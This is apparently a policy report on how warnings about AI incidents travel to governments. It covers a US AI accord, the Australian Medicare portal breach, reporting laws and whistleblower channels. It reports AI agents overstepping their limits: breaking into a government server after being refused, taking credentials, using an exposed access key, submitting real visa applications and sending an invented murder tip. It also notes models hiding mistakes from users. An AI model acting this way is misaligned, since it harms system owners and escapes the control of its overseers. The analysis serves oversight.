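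On 29 September, five days after the dinner, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the arrangements. The controls should stop AI systems from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That closely matches what happened in July, so the accord addressed one specific danger, but it left out most of what people had asked for.

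| Who asked | Request | In the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Altman | Slower development | No limit on pace |
| Amodei and Altman | Government guardrails | Voluntary checks, which could later become law |
| ARI and other advocates | Publish the framework for reviewing models | Not covered |

The outcome is much closer to Sacks and Huang's position. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally" binding, but nobody can enforce it, and The Free Press Journal describes it as thin on details in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Amodei signed it anyway. He may have thought that an outside auditor was worth having, or that refusing would lead to another fight between Anthropic and the administration. Zuckerberg described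 the accord as a start. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force.

### Access, responsibility and public pressure

Personal access best explains how quickly warnings moved. Jassy reached a cabinet secretary within a day because he was already on the phone to the White House, and Zuckerberg turned a dinner conversation into a signed document in less than a week. But access didn't guarantee the desired decision. Amodei had met Wiles in April, yet he reportedly spent a weekend in June calling officials without getting the suspension reversed. Days later he was in the same room as Trump at the G7 summit, but the controls stayed in place for almost two more weeks.

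A concrete threat to something an official is responsible for explains the April meeting better. Bessent is responsible for the financial system, and he knew that Fedwire had no full substitute. This also fits the weak result in September, since the July attacks hit outside organisations and no cabinet secretary was clearly responsible for them. It fits June less well, because although Bessent took Jassy's call, Lutnick issued the order and didn't mention banks. CISA's case shows that responsibility alone isn't enough, since it had a duty to protect infrastructure but couldn't even get access to the model. The engineer with the water pump finding should therefore look for an official who is responsible for the water supply and has the power to act.

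Public pressure can't explain why officials acted in April or June. Bessent called in the bankers on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, two days before the press reported the meeting. In June the outcry from cyber security experts came after the suspension and opposed it. Public pressure was probably strongest in September, when the warnings produced only voluntary promises. It may still explain why there was an accord at all, since a reassuring document is useful to a president who thinks AI has a branding problem and to companies worried about regulation.

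Costs may matter more than any of these.

| Decision | Time taken | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with the banks | About a week after Bessent's call with technology companies | Hardly anyone |
| Executive order | 56 days after the Mythos launch | Developers that choose to take part |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | One day after Jassy's call | Anthropic and its users |
| Accord | About two months after Anthropic disclosed its incidents | Companies that choose to comply |

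The administration gave up little in any of these decisions, and the most forceful one was against a company that many officials already disliked. Slowing AI development would have meant abandoning one of Trump's main policies, and he didn't agree to it even when the heads of two leading developers supported it.

Four decisions by the same small group can't show which explanation is right, especially because the decisions affected each other. For example, White House officials sent Jassy to Bessent in June because Bessent had taken charge of the response to Mythos in April. A proper test would also need to include warnings that officials heard and ignored, which people who leak to journalists seldom mention.

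## What happened when Australia received a warning through a public inbox?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI later reported it by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what officials did next. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, built an hour-by-hour timeline from them. Readers can therefore follow this warning largely in the officials' own words, unlike the conversations in Washington.

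### What the agent did

The agent ran on an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked it to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up overall figures on the national health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file.

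The harm was slight. The portal was an old website separate from the main Medicare system, and investigators have found no sign that the agent saw anyone's medical records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age). The case therefore shows much more about how a warning reaches a government than about how a government responds to grave danger. If a model had shut off a city's water, its developer might have phoned a minister, and officials might have worked through the weekend. But an urgent email to the same inbox could have sat unread for just as long, because nobody knows how serious an email is before opening it.

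### Ninety-two days

| When (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | What happened | Days since previous step | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent entered the portal | | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed the public inbox | 29 | OpenAI |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, found the email | 1 | Government |
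| 14 September | They began checking whether the flaw was real | 3 | Government |
| 15 September | They confirmed it, told the Australian Signals Directorate (5:26 p.m.) and took the portal offline (6 p.m.) | 1 | Government |
| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefed Gallagher's senior advisers | 2 | Government |
| 18 September | Gallagher met the agency | 1 | Government |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber officials and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | 1 | Government |

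Other reports, such as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, date the intrusion to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in San Francisco.

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days, or 90 percent, but says it didn't know about the intrusion for the first 54. From 12 August onward, it accounts for 29 of the 38 days, about three-quarters. Services Australia also missed the intruder on its own server throughout those 83 days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email (Information Age).

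Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Gallagher admitted staff checked the inbox only once a day, that it attracted hoaxes and that the agency could manage it better. The email arrived early on Thursday and staff found it on Friday afternoon, 35 and a half hours later. A check at the same time every day would have found it within 24 hours, so staff either missed it on Thursday or checked at irregular times. The weekend then added more delay.

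Staff acted faster once they had confirmed the flaw, telling the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency, and taking the portal offline the same day. This was about 135 hours after the email was sent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. By that measure the response was slow, although another attacker would first have had to find the flaw, which OpenAI had not made public.

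The warning then took four days to reach the prime minister's office. The delay didn't leave the portal exposed, but it may have held up a wider search for other intrusions, which a single agency was badly placed to organise. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

### An email that looked routine

TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* calls the email "almost jaunty" and notes that it ended with "Best". The email's framing mattered more than its tone. OpenAI's security team first reported "a security vulnerability", then explained how a model had run instructions on the server and listed what the model had read and written. The team recommended that the agency investigate the vulnerability, and offered a briefing and evidence.

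OpenAI's email was much like those that independent researchers send when they find flaws in government websites, which is what the inbox is for. OpenAI also had more important news to report. Its AI model had broken into a government server without anyone telling it to, and OpenAI had known for a month. A careful reader could have worked out part of this, because OpenAI did disclose that the model had used the flaw. But the passages that Information Age and TechRadar quote from the email don't give the date of the intrusion, mention the other Australian websites or ask the reader to tell anyone senior. If OpenAI had started with "On 18 June one of our AI models broke into your server without our permission", nobody would have taken the email for routine mail.

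The inbox was a proper place to report a flaw, and OpenAI's email gave technical details to the people who could fix it. A letter to the minister might have waited longer in a correspondence queue. But OpenAI's mistake was to use only the inbox. It had an Australian team, which ASD contacted on 16 September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also met Marles about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' reports. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. In Washington that June, Amazon's Andy Jassy had reached a cabinet secretary within a day.

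### What "low impact" left out

When staff escalated the incident on 15 September, they marked its impact as "low", which fairly described the damage. But the incident deserved a prime minister's attention because it was apparently the first time an AI agent had broken into a government system on its own, and a damage rating can't show that.

The submission that reached Gallagher's office on 18 September also called the incident "low impact", though it mentioned the wide media interest in AI security incidents. It stated that there was "currently no evidence" that anyone's records or any credentials had been accessed. OpenAI had written in its email that "our review found no evidence" of this. Leaving out "our review" was another case of uncertainty absorption, because the minister could no longer see that the assurance had started with the company whose model broke in. The agency may have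 had evidence of its own by then, but its staff were still checking OpenAI's account against the logs that day.

The assurance about credentials turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to the passages Gibson reproduces.

Treating the matter as a cyber incident also affected who heard about it. Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, had informed ASD but not the government's AI specialists at Australia's AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026. On Saturday 19 September someone in Gallagher's office texted him to ask whether the institute was involved. He replied that his team had concentrated on "verification, mitigation and hunt" and that he could talk to the institute the next week. The staffer suggested Monday, "as we will get asked when they were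 advised". The institute's general manager contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

### Why a break-in can take longer to publish

On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set rules for disclosing this kind of behaviour. It came with six reports of models misbehaving, such as by hiding mistakes from users. The company was under pressure to be more open. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters had reported early that month that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident.

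Any employee can flag a case under OpenAI's framework. Safety and alignment staff then investigate the case and assign it to one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes these tracks.

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | No fixed time |

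Cases that affect a third party go on the slow track, where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". The public may therefore hear within a week or two about a model that hid a mistake, but wait much longer to hear about one that broke into somebody's server. The delay makes sense because publishing a flaw before the owner has fixed it would help attackers. Tom's Hardware suggests the slow track explains why the Medicare case wasn't among the six reports.

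That reason applies only to telling the public. The server's owner needs to know immediately. Gulf News reports that a slow-track case may involve telling third parties, but mentions no deadline for doing so. If OpenAI had applied its 12-day target to notifying Services Australia, counting from 12 August, it would have written by 28 August, 13 days earlier than it did.

On the morning of 18 September one of Gallagher's staff read about the framework's deadlines in the press and emailed McDonald to ask whether OpenAI was going to publish the Medicare breach. McDonald later texted that he would ask the company to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. Worry about publicity may have hastened the calls to the prime minister's office the next day. It can't explain why Gallagher took the matter seriously, since she had asked for an urgent meeting the day before the email.

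### OpenAI's explanation

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. On 6 October Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations. He said it had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

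OpenAI had some reason to wait for more evidence. It was searching through billions of agent runs and has now notified more than 100 organisations around the world. A mistaken notice would waste the recipient's time, and checking one can take a lot of work. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to check this one. But waiting makes most sense when acting has serious downsides, as it would for a minister deciding whether to hold back a model. Sending an email takes little effort, and the sender can correct it later. OpenAI waited 29 days and still got the credentials wrong. Services Australia held some of the missing facts in its server logs, so OpenAI could have learned more by telling the agency earlier.

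Partial information can also mislead people. On 24 September Marles said that the agents' dealings with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal". Four days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key to a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics. OpenAI was unsure how much of this should have been accessible. Marles's statement was too reassuring, but even an incomplete account gave the public and the agencies something to check.

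Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future and said it was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Dave Orr, the head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems and would report any "within a matter of days, or sooner". However, The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic had itself reported similar incidents months after they happened.

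### The review and the proposed rules

A taskforce led by the prime minister's department carried out a rapid review, and the government later accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator that could test models independently and impose large penalties. Officials will also consider criminal penalties, including an offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

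Accounts differ on how firm the reporting rule is. HeadTopics describes a recommendation for mandatory reporting within a set time, while UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian, reports that the review asked the government to consider such a rule. Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would require companies to notify the government properly. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which should make them less likely to wait until they know everything. Some American and European rules already set deadlines, but it is still unclear how long Australian companies would have to report.

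The review also covers the government's part in the delay. Agencies will get clearer rules on when to report and escalate a cyber incident, and they are to disconnect or shut down systems that don't need to be online. Gallagher has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

A reporting deadline for companies would have saved more time than faster handling by officials. If OpenAI had reported the breach three days after recording it, and the government had still taken nine, the prime minister's office would have known on 24 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If OpenAI had reported it when it did and officials had taken only one day, the office would have known eight days earlier. But a deadline that ran from when a company knew of a breach would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded this one, and a company could avoid such a deadline by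 not looking hard for breaches.

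## Which formal channels carry AI warnings upward, and how well do they work?

OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to an inbox that nobody had to treat as urgent. A formal channel specifies in advance who may send a warning, what event requires one, how quickly it must be delivered, who has to read it and whether anyone has to answer. Most of the channels now open to AI warnings define the sender's duties more clearly than the reader's.

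### From the laboratory to the board

If the engineer in the water pump case works for a developer, her finding first goes through the company's safety framework, its published policy for managing catastrophic risks. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and advises management, which makes the decisions, overseen by a committee of the board. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide and inform the board. At either company, the directors would normally hear about her finding from managers who had already decided what to do.

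*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, was 20 percent. The median for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most of the 12 frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto.

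These scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may tell its directors more or less than its framework requires. But a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 75 percent on governance, so the low scores don't result from criteria that no developer will meet.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. A company that wrote only that it "may consider" a pause would hardly violate its framework by carrying on, so the law may encourage companies to write vague frameworks.

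On 3 December 2026 the companies that had signed the September accord agreed on dates with the White House. Each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Directors could then have a source of bad news besides management. Its usefulness will depend on whether the auditor reports to the directors or to the managers whose work it checks.

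### Twenty visa applications

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised, as Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

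*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when the form failed to load, it found the real one and submitted that. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) points out that Anthropic's report describes such a case without naming the agency, so this explanation of the visa applications is likely but unconfirmed.

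The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had announced five days earlier, responded on 9 October. Its leaders wrote that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, calling this "not optional" and a critical national security obligation. They also demanded cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers.

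The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force can't create a legal duty through a statement alone, and *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. Companies still had reason to take the threat seriously, because one of the task force's four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can already take companies to court for unfair or deceptive practices.

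The Super Intelligence Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules. They asked Emil Michael of the Pentagon to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Michael knows the technology and has authority. But he has led the Pentagon's campaign to remove obstacles to AI, and Anthropic would be sending its most embarrassing findings to an official who still called it a supply-chain risk in November.

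### What counts as an incident

The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. As Hoefer explains, the agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

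The visa applications seem to fit the first definition. The engineer's finding is harder to classify. If she told the model to attack the pumps, it followed instructions, and the result shows a dangerous ability rather than a loss of control. If she told it to stay out of the testers' files and it took the password anyway, that could be a control incident. The company might have to report only 4 of the 9 runs, out of 30, although a water utility would care about all 9.

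The agencies also want developers to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the cause of each failure and strengthen controls before restarting a system. These steps could help companies notice problems sooner. In another case Anthropic disclosed in October, a model being tested on 18 July invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police through a website. A spam filter caught it before detectives saw it. PJ Media reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October.

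### From threats to incentives

On 17 October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the force, said that it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). He said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." On 4 November Michael promised a list of the laws that already apply to developers. He argued that without a framework the public could trust, "535 legislators" would write a rule that "could kill the industry" (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

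By the time the force met again on 12 November, officials had shifted their emphasis from punishing people to protecting people from punishment. Accounts differ on whom they wanted to protect.

| Account of the meeting | Who would benefit |
|---|---|
| CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* | Operators of critical infrastructure that disclose weaknesses and attacks |
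| Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* | Companies whose reasonable defences an AI attack overwhelmed |
| Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg | AI companies that report serious security incidents |

A water utility and the developer whose model attacked it need different reasons to report the attack. Excusing the utility from liability would help the government hear about attacks from victims, but it would do nothing for a developer's lawyer who worries that a candid report will become evidence in a lawsuit. According to Bloomberg, officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension. Agencies can restrain their own enforcement, but they can't stop a private lawsuit or bind a state's attorney general.

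Michael told the same meeting that he was making progress on national reporting standards. The milestones announced on 3 December cover auditors, internal controls and board committees, but set no deadline for telling the government about an incident. Reporting incidents to the federal government was therefore still a political demand that December, with no known legal penalty for ignoring it.

### Deadlines in California, New York and Europe

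Two states and the European Union have gone further. The table compares their rules with the two federal texts of October.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes, since January 2026 |
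| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Serious safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | State regulator | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, but not the code |
| Task force statement | AI companies | Incident involving their models | Immediately | Government and those affected | No |
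| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developers of AI agents | Control incident or near-miss | Voluntary | The three agencies | No |

These deadlines bind the company. They don't oblige a governor or a minister to read the report, decide anything or reply.

California's reporting rule is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that California officials judged the Hugging Face attack not to meet the threshold. The visa applications and the false murder tip probably wouldn't meet it either. OpenAI did notify European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but the European rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers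 share the lessons with each other.

The engineer's finding would trigger none of the three laws, because the pumps existed only in a simulation. But California requires the largest developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The company could include her result there if it judged the result important enough.

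### The European panel's qualified alert

In the EU, outside experts can raise a warning themselves. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, chosen by the European Commission for their technical knowledge, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is powerful enough for the Act's rules on systemic risk to apply.

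The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The experts can add anything else they think relevant, including information they gathered themselves. They need only have reason to suspect a danger, which is sensible because they can't see inside the company. To get the company's documents, they must ask the Commission to request them.

The Commission may then assess the matter by demanding information and testing the model, and it can eventually order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the product. Before using these powers, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. But the article on alerts sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to act. A duty to publish its reasons for not acting would add little work and would let outsiders see whether it had understood the warning.

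No qualified alert is publicly known. The article doesn't require the panel to publish one, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts have found nothing alarming, lacked the information to judge, or written to the Commission privately.

### From UK AISI to ministers

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its testers are civil servants, and their findings can go up through the department to the technology secretary like any other official advice. Outside laboratories lack this route, but no law specifies which results a minister must see, or how soon.

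Governments have also created shorter routes to leaders through appointments. When the institute began as a taskforce in 2023, its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister. In 2025 Keir Starmer made Jade Leung his AI adviser while she remained the institute's chief technology officer. An adviser who knows the tests can correct a misleading one-line summary before the prime minister repeats it. But this arrangement lasts only while the people involved keep their jobs and get on, and it leaves one person to decide which findings are worth the prime minister's time.

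UK AISI also publishes many results, so ministers can learn of them from the press or an opposition MP. Published results reach more people than a memo, but they can't include findings that would help attackers. Ministers can't use the institute to enforce anything, because it has no power to hold back a model.

### Between Washington and Beijing

Delo calls a channel for reporting AI incidents between the United States and China the most concrete result of the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Each government could use it to tell the other that an attack came from a runaway AI agent rather than from its army. But neither government can pass on what its companies haven't disclosed. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the American government does, but it divides AI oversight among the cyberspace administration, the industry and science ministries, the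 planning commission and others. Many of China's best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or logs.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined. Officials could make refusal less likely by using the new line for small incidents first, so that a message on it wouldn't by itself signal a crisis.

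Chinese leaders have long received warnings through *neican*, or internal reference reports. Journalists at the state news agency write these for officials, not the public, as do ministries and research institutes. A leader who thinks a report is important may write an instruction on it, called a *pishi*, and lower officials must then respond. This duty is stronger than the one most Western channels impose, but it begins only when a leader has read the report and chosen to comment.

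Chinese institutions often reward researchers whose reports earn a comment from a leader. This encourages experts to raise dangers the leadership has missed, but also to write about whatever it already cares about. Leaders also hear from experts in person. In April 2025, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo on AI at a session where Xi spoke of unprecedented risks. The internal reports are secret, so outsiders can't tell which warnings were sent to leaders before that session or what came of them.

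### When the message is a disagreement

The channels described so far mostly carry official findings. Others are for employees who think their superiors are making a mistake, and these differ most in what the recipient has to do.

| Channel | Who may use it | Trigger | Deadline | Who must read it | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department Dissent Channel | Employees | Disagreement with policy | Reply normally due in 30 to 60 working days | Policy Planning Staff, for the secretary | Yes |
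| Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing opinions process | Employees | Disagreement on a professional matter | Internal targets | Review panel | Yes, and the employee can appeal |
| Intelligence whistleblower complaint | Employees and contractors | "Urgent concern" | 14 days for the inspector general, then 7 for the agency head | Both, then Congress's intelligence committees | The employee must learn what was done |
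| Internal process under SB 53 | Developers' risk staff | Catastrophic danger or breach of the law | Monthly updates | The company; directors and officers each quarter | Yes |

The State Department set up its dissent channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. The best-known messages sent through it changed little. That April, Archer Blood, the American consul in Dacca, sent one in which 20 officials condemned their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon kept his policy, and Blood lost his post. Fifty-one diplomats used the channel in 2016 to call for military strikes on the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them.

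On 13 July 2021, about two dozen staff at the American embassy in Kabul sent a message warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urging a faster evacuation. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, read it and replied. The White House announced evacuation flights the next day, but officials had already been preparing them. Kabul fell on 15 August. The record doesn't show how much difference the warning made.

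Famous cases probably make the State Department's Dissent Channel look less effective than it is, because nobody has a reason to leak a message that quietly persuades an assistant secretary. Those cases also concern policy, where a president may reasonably overrule 51 diplomats. The historian Hannah Gurman is more critical, arguing that the department used the channel partly to keep dissent internal.

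The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process was made for technical disputes. Three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review the case and write a decision. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that newly studied faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. The panel disagreed with him in 2014, and so did the official who heard his appeal. The commission's decision didn't change, which was the right outcome if the panel was right. Peck did get a reasoned answer from people who had examined his evidence, which the engineer in the water pump case might never get.

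Inspectors general investigate agencies from within and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can expose a problem but can't order anyone to fix it. Even strict deadlines for forwarding complaints to Congress can fail if officials dispute that a complaint qualifies. In August 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine both credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within the required seven days, because government lawyers advised that it wasn't an "urgent concern" as the law defined it. Congress obtained it in late September, only after the inspector general revealed that it existed. Congress later gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide what is urgent.

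Evidence from companies is broader, though less direct. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports at American companies and found that companies with more reports later had about 7 percent fewer lawsuits and paid about 20 percent less in settlements. Managers may have fixed problems early because employees told them, or well-run companies may get both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Neither explanation supports the common fear that many reports mean a company is in trouble.

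### What protects AI staff who speak up

Retaliation is a serious risk. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large corporate frauds in the United States. In 82 percent of the cases where an employee exposed the fraud under their own name, the employee reported being fired, being pushed out or having their job changed.

No general federal law protects AI employees who report a danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might win large majorities in both parties after the November elections. Wiblin favours such laws, so this prediction may be optimistic. A bill would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a veto.

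Older laws cover some AI warnings. Employees of publicly traded companies have some protection if they report that their company misled investors, which could include a false claim about safety. Federal contractors can report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who thinks a model might cause a disaster, but can't say how or when, would struggle to prove that the danger was specific.

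SB 53 covers people at frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run the anonymous internal process in the table. As written, that process is one of the better channels for the engineer, because her concern reaches the directors within three months and she gets a monthly update. But a colleague in sales who saw the same log might not be covered. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, though it also helps most when a company has broken a rule.

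### Triggers, CRITIC and dissent that must be resolved

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes channels for warnings in case the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence. It takes no position on whether the government should. The proposals draw on expert interviews and precedents from other fields. Nobody has tested them together, but they would fill several of the gaps above.

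Under one proposal, technical staff would report on a model at regular intervals (perhaps quarterly), whenever the project's effective computing power grew by a set factor, and whenever the model showed an ability on a list agreed in advance. Effective computing power includes gains from better algorithms. The proposal cites company frameworks in which the factor was 2 at OpenAI, 4 at Anthropic and 6 at Google DeepMind. If effective computing power grew a thousandfold, staff would report nine times at a factor of 2, four times at 4 and three times at 6. A listed ability would require a report well before it was dangerous enough to require a pause.

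For emergencies, she proposes copying CRITIC, the system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, the time these messages took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 account, any official could write a message, but only the NSA could transmit it. The NSA's automated system then delivered it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department still practises delivering these messages in under ten minutes.

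CRITIC would have made little difference to the AI cases of 2026. It saved about eight and a half hours, whereas Anthropic took 81 days to detect and report the false murder tip. A fast channel helps once someone has recognised an emergency, but it carries errors just as quickly, and the false report about the Chinese ship moved quickly without CRITIC. The practice runs may be more useful to copy, because they would show whether an official who received such a message at three in the morning knew what to do.

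Hastings-Woodhouse wants disagreements to go through a channel that must resolve them, as the nuclear commission's does, not just record them. A surrogate could argue the employee's case to keep her anonymous. Everyone on a small team might still guess who she was, but an official who only suspects her has a weaker excuse for punishing her.

She would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. The halt would need only one designated colleague to carry it out, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the project's board. For the first hour or so, this reverses the burden of proof that defeated the Challenger engineers. It would also let a saboteur halt a run. As an alternative, she suggests allowing staff only to request a pause, which would be safer against sabotage but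 slower in an emergency.

### What fixed triggers cost

With a fixed trigger, an engineer doesn't have to decide whether her finding is important enough to bother anyone. But it also gives people a reason to fight over the trigger's exact wording.

Suppose developers must report any model that shuts off the simulated pumps in at least 9 of 30 runs. Chance alone makes this unreliable.

| True success rate | Chance that one test triggers a report | Chance that three separate tests all do |
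|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 57% | 18% |
| 40% | 91% | 74% |

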